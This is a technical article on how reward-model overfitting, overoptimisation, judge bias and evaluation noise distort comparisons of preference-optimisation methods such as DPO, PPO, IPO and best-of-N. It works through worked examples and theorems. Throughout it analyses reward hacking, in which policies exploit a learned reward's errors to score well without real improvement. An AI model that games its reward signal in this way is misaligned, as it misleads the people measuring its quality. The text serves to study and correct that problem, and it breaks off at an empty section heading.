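# How reward-model overfitting and evaluation noise distort comparisons of preference-optimisation methods

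## What a comparison of preference-optimisation methods measures

Preference optimisation trains a language model to produce responses that people, or a stand-in for people, prefer in pairwise comparisons. Developers usually apply it late in building a chatbot, once the model can write fluently and follow instructions. It suits qualities that are hard to define. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, but most readers can pick the better of two summaries, and preference optimisation turns many such choices into a training signal.

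Researchers have proposed many preference-optimisation methods, and the paper introducing each one normally includes a table in which it beats its predecessors. In *SimPO*, for example, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) reported gains over the most popular alternative of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a language model acting as judge prefers the model's response to that of a fixed baseline model. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) put SimPO and several rivals through one training pipeline, tuned each carefully, and found that the advantages reported earlier often disappeared. Win rates evidently depend on more than the merits of the methods being compared.

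### From comparisons to a trained policy

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training begins from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, in which researchers sample two responses to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and store the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$.

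Most methods then assume that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical quality, its true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

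Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a forum post, and there are three candidates: an accurate summary with a true reward of 1, and a vague one and a padded one, each with a true reward of 0. The model predicts that readers will choose the accurate summary over either of the others 73% of the time, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Real readers may not fit the model. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) illustrates how much it assumes. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, A must beat C with probability 0.778, whatever readers actually think of A and C.

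Since nobody can observe the true reward, researchers estimate it. They train a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss falls as the winners' scores rise above the losers'. The number that comes out is a proxy reward, an estimate that stands in for the true one. The last step looks for a policy that earns a high proxy reward without moving far from the reference policy:

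$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit (a nat) of divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately and prevents it from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers.

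This objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

in which each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate for a real language model, so every practical method has to approach the solution by some other route.

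### Two families of methods

Reward-scored methods generate fresh responses, score them with the reward model and favour those that score well. The best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which treats each token as a separate decision and clips each update so that the policy changes in small steps. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that much of PPO's complexity is unnecessary when the starting model is already well trained; in their runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time. They instead used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated the whole response as one decision. REINFORCE raises or lowers a response's probability according to how far its reward is above or below a baseline. In the variant they favoured, REINFORCE leave-one-out, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of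 the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares responses to the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward and usually dividing by its standard deviation. Best-of-N sampling is also a reward-scored method, but it does not change the model's weights. It draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score.

Direct methods do without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) by solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The troublesome constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Putting that difference into the reward-model loss yields a loss for the policy itself. If $\rho_\theta(y)$ denotes the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which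 training has changed the probability of a response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

A researcher can minimise this loss on a fixed dataset of preference pairs, without sampling during training. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the winner's and loser's log-ratios towards a fixed target, so the gap cannot grow without limit. SimPO drops the reference policy, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and adds a target margin between the winner's reward and the loser's.

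### Where a learned reward enters a study

Even a study of direct methods may depend on a learned reward, which can label the data, supply the training signal, or score the results. In one set-up, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a learned model called PairRM, and kept the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. A direct method trained on those pairs has no reward model of its own, but its training labels contain PairRM's errors. When they replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, performance improved markedly.

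*ORPO* (2024), a paper on another direct method, used a reward model with 350 million parameters to provide the training signal for PPO and one with 1.3 billion parameters to score the finished models' outputs. Both reward models were trained on the same datasets. Where the preference comparisons in those datasets were misleading, both could learn the same mistake, and PPO could then score higher by exploiting it. A learned score also affects results, less visibly, when researchers use it to choose which checkpoint from a run to report.

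Reward-scored methods are more exposed to errors in the training signal because the policy keeps producing new responses and training strengthens whichever ones score well. Some of these responses are good and others merely have inflated scores, and nothing in the procedure separates the two. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that optimising a fixed learned reward almost always raises that reward but does not always raise the true one.

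A direct method trained on human labels has no external score to optimise against, but it still fits a reward. In the DPO loss, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ takes the place of the reward and is called the implicit reward. It is fitted to the same pairs with the same logistic loss as a separate reward model, and it can be wrong in similar ways. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO extrapolates wrongly to responses missing from the data and, as a side effect, lowers the probability of preferred responses that the data do contain. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, connect this weakness to coverage: the guarantees for methods such as DPO depend on how well the data cover the responses of every policy, when ideally they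 would depend on coverage of a single good policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), recounting the case for IPO, notes that a separate reward model also acts as a regulariser, and that without one DPO may assign all the probability to a single response.

### Four kinds of error in one example

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyses a toy problem with the same true rewards as the three summaries: 1, 0 and 0. Applied to the summaries, its dataset compares the accurate one with the vague one 1,000 times and with the padded one once. The reader in that single comparison has a 27% chance of picking the padded summary. If that happens, training can keep lowering the loss by raising the padded summary's score, because that summary appears in no other comparison. This is reward-model overfitting, in which the reward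 model fits a chance result in its training comparisons and misjudges new ones. In practice, it shows up as a loss on held-out comparisons that gets worse after one pass through the data. For this reason, the most common practice is to stop after a single pass, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

Overoptimisation happens to the policy. Suppose somebody stops the reward model's training early, when it scores the accurate summary at 1, the vague one at 0 and the padded one at 1.1. Suppose also that the reference policy gives each summary a probability of one third. The exact solution then fixes the policy for any $\beta$:

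| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.73 | 1.09 | 0.12 |

At first the policy improves by moving probability away from the vague summary, which scores low on both the proxy reward and the true reward. Once the vague summary has almost no probability left, the policy can raise the proxy reward only by moving probability from the accurate summary to the padded one, which lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the size of this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Overfitting and overoptimisation often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A reward model can overfit before anyone has trained a policy on it, and a policy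 can overoptimise a reward model whose errors have another cause, such as the model being too small to represent human taste.

Judge bias and evaluation noise arise only when someone scores the finished policy. Suppose the judge favours longer summaries and treats the padded one as if its reward were 1.5. It will pick the padded summary over the accurate one 62% of the time, whereas readers would do so 27% of the time. This difference is judge bias, and using ten thousand prompts instead of a hundred would not reduce it.

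Evaluation noise can favour either method. A judge with exactly the readers' tastes prefers the accurate summary in 73% of its verdicts on average, but if it gives only ten verdicts, there is about a 10% chance that the accurate summary won't win a majority. Using more prompts reduces this error, as does removing needless randomness. For example, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses a reward model to simulate human raters. The simulator gives random verdicts for training, but the assessment uses the underlying preference probabilities directly.

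### Win rate as the yardstick

In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tested methods on writing positive film reviews, with preference labels generated by a sentiment classifier. The classifier gave them the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence for each method. They had no such function for summarisation and dialogue, so they reported win rates with GPT-4 as the judge. Most later work has also lacked a true reward function.

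Zhang and Ranganath gave a more principled reason for using win rate. They asked which ways of scoring a model follow from preference data alone, and set two conditions. Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with one prompt, one response from the model and one from an opponent: the score must rise whenever the probability that the model's response wins rises. Prevalence-consistency concerns averaging. Each comparison must count in proportion to how often the prompt occurs, how often the model gives that response, and how often the opponent gives the other. They proved that a score meets both conditions only if it has the form

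$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_0}\big[h\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. With $h(p)=p$ this is the ordinary win rate.

Several familiar measures fail the test, including the DPO loss and a model's accuracy at ranking stored pairs of responses. Ranking accuracy fails because the model may hardly ever produce the responses in those pairs. The DPO loss can fall along with the win rate, because training can improve the ordering of two stored responses while moving probability towards bad responses that aren't in the data. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

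Average true reward passes if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because it then equals, up to a constant, the score in which $h$ is the log-odds function. It can still disagree with the ordinary win rate. Against an opponent whose responses all have a reward of 0, a policy whose responses all have a reward of 1 wins 73% of the time. A policy whose responses have rewards of 4 and −1 equally often has a higher average reward, 1.5, but wins only 63% of the time. The two measures rank the policies in opposite orders even though neither contains an error.

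The proof starts from the probability $p$ that the intended raters prefer one response to another. A benchmark uses a judge's verdicts instead, and the theorem does not justify this substitution.

### The parts of a measured difference

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy or, when the score is a win rate, the win rate that the intended raters would give it. The score that a study reports for method A is then

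$$S_A = J(\pi_A) + b(\pi_A) + \varepsilon_A,$$

where $b$ is the systematic error of the evaluation and $\varepsilon$ its random error. The systematic error depends on the policy, since a judge with a liking for length overrates the policies that write at length. For two methods,

$$S_A - S_B = \big[J(\pi_A) - J(\pi_B)\big] + \big[b(\pi_A) - b(\pi_B)\big] + \big[\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B\big].$$

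The bracketed terms are the true difference, the bias difference and the noise difference. A judge that scores both policies too low by the same amount does not distort the comparison, because the error cancels.

In a hypothetical comparison, a new method has a true win rate of 48% and an old one 50%. The new method writes longer responses, which raises its score from the judge by 3 points, while the old one gains 0.5. Chance adds another 0.8 points to the new method's score and lowers the old one's by 0.7. The published win rates are therefore 51.8% for the new method and 49.8% for the old one. The new method leads by 2 points although it is truly 2 points worse, because the judge's bias shifts the difference by 2.5 points and chance shifts it by 1.5.

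The judge's bias is the more lasting problem here, because adding prompts reduces only the noise. If the noise difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the worse method would come out ahead about 16% of the time from noise alone and about 60% of the time from noise and bias together. With a far larger set of prompts, the worse method would almost always come out ahead under this judge, but almost never under an unbiased one.

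In the DPO paper, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points. When also asked which was more concise, it preferred DPO's 54% of the time, and human raters preferred them 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that under the simpler instructions GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In a sample of a few hundred, chance could explain why DPO fell three points short of half. But GPT-4 judged the same summaries under both sets of instructions, so chance in the selection of posts cannot explain the seven-point difference between the two results.

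Errors in the reward model used to train a policy change the policy itself, so they are part of $J$, not $b$ or $\varepsilon$. If PPO overoptimises a poor reward model, its policy is worse, and even an error-free evaluation would show this. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that PPO is the worse algorithm, because a better reward model might have reversed the result. The reward model is then a confounder, a factor other than the method that differs between the arms of a comparison and affects the outcome. Unequal tuning and the randomness of a single training run affect $J$ in the same way.

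When the same learned reward is used to train and score a policy, training on its errors lowers $J$ and raises $b$, because the policy moves towards responses that the reward overrates. In the example of the three summaries, the proxy reward exceeds the true reward by 0.37 for the reference policy and by 0.97 for the policy at $\beta = 0.05$.

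## Theory of why optimising a learned reward overstates progress

Optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates as well as responses that are good, so the learned reward overstates the optimised policy's quality even if the reward model's errors average to zero over the reference policy's responses. Best-of-N sampling is the easiest case to analyse because its expected result often has an exact formula.

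### Selection inflates the score

Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, the true reward $R$ and the proxy reward $S$ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation $\rho$ is 0.7. Responses with a proxy reward of $s$ then have a mean true reward of $\rho s$. The highest of 16 independent standard normal draws is 1.77 on average. Given the winner's own score, the other 15 scores carry no further information about its true reward, so

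$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{winner}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_{16})\big] \approx 0.7 \times 1.77 \approx 1.24.$$

The true reward rises by 1.24 standard deviations while the score rises by 1.77, and the difference is error. One way to produce a correlation of 0.7 between the two is to add an independent Gaussian error with a variance of 1.04 to the true reward and rescale the sum. Before rescaling, the winner's average score is 2.52, of which 1.24 is true reward and 1.28 is error, even though the errors average zero over all responses.

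Selecting from more responses widens the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward, but the true reward still rises. At 1,000 responses, rather than 16, the proxy reward rises by 3.24 and the true reward by 2.27. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason. If the error is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and independent of the true reward, the slope of the mean true reward against the score $s$ is $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid S=s)/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which is never negative. A higher score therefore still indicates a better response on average, but less strongly than it appears to.

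Now suppose two teams have equally accurate reward models whose errors are independent, and each team uses its own model to pick the best of 16 responses. Both policies truly gain 1.24. If the first team's model then scores both, it gives the first policy 2.52 (before rescaling) and the second 1.24, so the first appears twice as good even though the two are equally good. Any errors the two models shared would narrow the gap.

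### What makes the true reward fall

A real decline needs something worse than independent Gaussian error. Let $Q(u)$ be the mean true reward of responses at quantile $u$ of the proxy reward, so that $Q(0.99)$ describes responses at the 99th percentile. The expected true reward of best-of-N sampling is

$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As $N$ grows, the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u=1$. With 64 responses, nearly half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_N$ can start to fall only if $Q$ does.

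One cause of a downturn is a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which the probability of an error falls slowly as the error grows. An extreme score can come from a high true reward or from a large error. Under Gaussian error, each additional unit of error reduces the probability by a growing factor, so an extreme score becomes more likely to reflect a high true reward than a large error. Under Laplace error the factor is constant, and the mean true reward levels off. Under a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's $t$, the factor shrinks towards one. A bad response is then almost as likely as a good one to get an extreme score, and with enough samples best-of-N does no better than a random draw. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with up to 512 responses, $t$-distributed errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom produced a decline at every tested correlation between proxy and true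 reward. Higher correlations delayed and reduced the decline.

Errors can also be larger for some responses than for others. A reward model has seen few examples of the responses that its training data cover thinly, so its errors there tend to be larger. As the policy moves away from the data, it produces more of these responses, and the most overrated ones get the top scores. If they are also worse on average, even Gaussian errors can cause a decline. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores spread more widely, accuracy first rises with the number of samples and then falls, and the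 best wrong answer catches up with the best right one after roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

With means one unit apart, the crossover comes near 7 samples if the spreads differ by 0.5, and near 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. An experimenter who stopped at 100 samples would see the problem only in the first case.

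Which responses the reward model overrates also matters. In an example with five possible outputs, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the results of selection exactly. With one proxy, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on a single bad output. With a second proxy, whose largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

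Gao and colleagues measured curves that rise and then fall in language models, but Gui and colleagues found few declines under best-of-N. They tested 13 existing reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them coding tasks, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response. Only one combination showed a statistically clear rise and fall, with accuracy peaking at two samples and dropping 5.9 percentage points by 32. But sampling 32 responses gives little information about the top thousandth of the distribution, which a policy can reach through training.

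A KL penalty does not always stop a policy from raising the proxy reward without improving the true reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward has heavy tails, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy almost always behaves like the reference policy, but with probability about $c/t$ it gives a response that scores above a very large threshold $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. If the heavy tail comes from error, the true reward need not improve. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without bound.

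Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly evidence of light tails. Even a policy that used the best adversarial text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward while moving more than 13 nats from the reference policy. This is reassuring about heavy tails, but their favourable result requires errors to be independent of quality, which they say is probably not the case in practice.

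### How much improvement the data can support

A reward model's errors depend on the amount of preference data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true reward a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model, each possible response $i$ has a true reward $R_i$, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, which represents how far preference data carry over from one prompt to another. The dataset contains at most $M$ comparisons, and whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt that will come later. The reference policy picks among the possible answers without knowing their rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy $\pi$ can use the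 comparisons, but its expected KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$ nats. Its gain $\Delta(\pi)$, the expected true reward minus $\mu$, satisfies

$$\Delta(\pi) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the limit set by $K$, it uses a standard inequality that holds for any distributions $P$ and $P_0$ and any function $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^{f}].$$

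Let $P$ describe the rewards, data and chosen response under the trained policy, and $P_0$ the same quantities under the reference policy. Let $f = t(R_J-\mu)$, where $J$ is the chosen response and $t>0$. The reference policy's choice does not depend on the rewards, so under $P_0$ the chosen reward is an ordinary normal draw, and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta(\pi) \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

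For the limit set by the data, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contain no information about the others, whose expected reward stays at $\mu$, so any gain has to come from responses that appear in a comparison. On average, at most $2pM$ of those are possible answers to the prompt. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of them exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. No policy can gain more than $\mathbb{E}[Z]$. Write $g$ for $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, the average of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ for a single response. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, and $g$ is at least 1, so

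$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,g \le (1+2pM)\,g.$$

Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the same minimisation completes the proof. The argument does not depend on how the policy uses the comparisons, so within this model the ceiling applies equally to PPO and DPO.

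If $M = 300{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$, then $\log(1+2pM) = \log 601$, or about 6.4 nats, and no policy can gain more than $3.58\sigma$. A policy allowed 2 nats can gain at most $2\sigma$, however much data there is. Beyond 6.4 nats, the amount of data sets the limit, and moving the policy further cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 17%, to $4.17\sigma$.

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a case that comes close to the upper bound. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals the full ranking, and the policy picks the best from a random handful of possible answers, few enough to stay within the KL limit. The gain is then at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Random labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model lower the constant but leave the form unchanged. This guarantee requires $p\sqrt{2M}$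 to be at least 4, which takes 8 million comparisons when $p = 0.001$, so only the upper bound applies in the example above.

The ceiling also does not imply that the true reward falls once $K$ passes the data limit. If the proxy reward were each response's expected true reward given the data, a policy's average proxy reward would equal its average true reward in expectation, so optimising further could never lower the true reward. A decline requires a reward model that falls short of this ideal, for instance one that gives a score based on one comparison as much weight as a score based on a thousand.

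For the experiment, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for human judgement and supply the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any $N$.

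With noiseless labels and the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, one in $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ 57.1%. The predicted curve explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. Results were nearly the same when exponential reweighting of the responses, an idealised version of KL-penalised training, replaced best-of-N.

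In the noisy-label condition, each label was drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The predicted form then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, although $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

These results are good evidence that returns to preference data diminish steeply. They are weaker evidence for a square-root relationship, since each fit has only ten points and $\log M$ fits almost as well. Paired tests on the two larger proxies with noiseless labels did favour the square root, however. The experiment involved no policy training, and it located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer working from human preferences does not have.

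### Methods stopped at different distances

Comparing two methods trained on the same data is therefore unfair if they stop at different KL divergences. In the example with 300,000 comparisons, a policy at 2 nats has a ceiling of $2\sigma$ and one at 6 nats a ceiling of $3.46\sigma$, whichever algorithms produced them. With an imperfect reward model, the policy that moved further can also have the lower true reward, because it may have passed its peak. Among the three summaries, the exact solution had a true reward of 0.42 at 0.23 nats and 0.27 at 0.52 nats. A study that treated those two stopping points as different methods would report a clear winner, even though the algorithm was the same.

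Giving every method the same $\beta$ does not make the comparison fair. The exact solution depends on the reward only through $r_\phi/\beta$, so doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The corresponding coefficient in IPO multiplies a different quantity, and SimPO has no reference policy. Training every method for the same number of steps does not make the comparison fair either, partly because the variance of the reward affects how fast a policy moves. It is fairer to plot true reward against KL divergence for each method, or to tune each method's stopping point with equal care.

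### Direct methods fit chance results too

DPO has a KL penalty built into its derivation, but Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that the penalty becomes ineffective when preferences are deterministic. If readers always prefer $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward to match that preference, and the exact solution then gives $y'$ zero probability for every finite $\beta$. The DPO loss for this pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, and $\beta$ affects how fast it falls but doesn't create a point at which it stops.

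Finite data can make uncertain preferences look deterministic. If 80% of readers prefer $y$, three readers will all choose it 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the regularising effect of a separate reward model to underfitting. In practice its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. In DPO, early stopping can replace some of this accidental regularisation.

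IPO, the proposed alternative, uses the preference probability as the reward instead of its log-odds. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. That is 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$, whereas DPO tends to 100% at both. In a simulation with three responses and one label per pair, DPO put all its probability on the overall winner at every penalty strength tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

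These examples give every response its own adjustable probability, whereas a language model's parameters each affect many responses at once. The simulations therefore demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how large its effect is in practice. IPO's protection is also incomplete. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses in a pair, so both can lose probability to responses outside the data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* finds that in a setting with a restricted set of possible rewards, a large $\beta$ keeps DPO from overfitting but strongly biases it towards the reference policy.

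Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, showed that reward hacking can occur even when preferences are moderate and rewards are bounded. They distinguish two types, both caused by responses that the data cover poorly. In Type I, the policy adopts a bad response that looks good by chance. In Type II, it abandons a good response that looks bad by chance.

One of their constructions for Type I has the same true rewards as the three summaries. Each of its $N$ comparisons compares the accurate summary with the padded one with probability $1/N$, and with the vague one otherwise. The padded summary has at least a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and it then wins 27% of the time. So with a probability of at least 10%, the only comparison involving the padded summary is misleading. This probability does not vanish as the dataset grows, because the padded summary still appears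 in only about one comparison on average.

Rashidinejad and Tian limit the policy so that no response can be more than $e$ times as probable as another, and they even supply the correct settings for the two well-covered summaries. After the misleading comparison, DPO, IPO and SimPO all still raise the padded summary's probability as far as the limit allows. The resulting policy has a true reward of 0.42, while the best permitted policy would have 0.58.

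In the Type II example, the rarely compared response is the only good one, and training starts from the best permitted policy. If that response loses a single comparison by chance, DPO and SimPO move to a uniform distribution, and the true reward drops from 0.58 to 0.33. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one is only 0.12 nats, so a small divergence does not prove that the harm is small. Two methods designed to resist overoptimisation fail in the same way. DPO+SFT adds a term that raises the probability of preferred responses, and χPO adds a stronger divergence penalty but still fails here when its $\beta$ is at most 1.

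Their method, POWER-DL, counters Type I with a pessimistic reward estimate and Type II with labels that fade for rarely seen pairs. They have proofs for each part separately but none for the combination. The practical evidence for POWER-DL is its benchmark win rates, which depend on the metric. In one of the four settings, it had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, at 49.0%, but its plain win rate was 43.8%, below the 45.6% of a rival method, ROPO.

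### Provable guarantees and their assumptions

A guarantee against overoptimisation usually takes the form of a promise that the learned policy will be nearly as good as any policy whose responses the data cover well. One measure of coverage for a comparison policy $\pi^\star$ is

$$C^\star = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y} \frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Suppose that for some prompt 90% of the responses in the data are good, 9% mediocre and 1% bad, with one response of each kind. For a policy that always gives the good response, $C^\star$ is 1.1. For the worst-covered policy it is 100. Because DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy, a rare response can spoil them even if no sensible policy would choose it.

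χPO and DPO+SFT have guarantees that depend on $C^\star$ alone, but they require the data to come from the reference policy or from another policy that the developer knows. Many public datasets violate this condition. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Barla and colleagues removed the requirement with an algorithm called PEPO. It splits the preference data into $L$ parts and trains a cautious version of DPO on each. For every response, it takes the lowest probability that any of the $L$ policies assigns, after an adjustment for each prompt, and rescales the results to add up to one. A lucky label in one part of the data can then raise a response in only one policy, and the minimum cancels the effect.

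Their theorem bounds PEPO's shortfall against any comparison policy, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and depends on $C^\star$, but doesn't require knowledge of $\pi_{\text{data}}$. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that true rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, and that prompts and responses form a finite table whose entries the policy can each set separately. Language models are far from meeting the last assumption. With 1,000 prompts, 100 possible responses to each and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 67 policies, and the bound is useful only with far more than 10 million comparisons. Barla and colleagues used two or three policies for most models in their experiments.

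In those experiments, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off once $L$ was large enough. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not select its best checkpoint. With each method at its best epoch, PEPO won 76% of comparisons on a Llama model, compared with 71% for χPO and 70% for DPO+SFT. The pattern fits the theory, but the scores come from AlpacaEval 2, so they include any bias in its judge.

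## Experiments in which a large reward model stands in for people

Measuring overoptimisation requires the true reward of many thousands of responses from policies at every stage of training, and people are too slow and expensive to provide it. Gao and colleagues, and later Aouad and colleagues, used a large gold reward model instead. This model both labels the training comparisons and scores the finished policies, so the experimenter can plot proxy and true reward side by side.

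### Labelling, training and scoring

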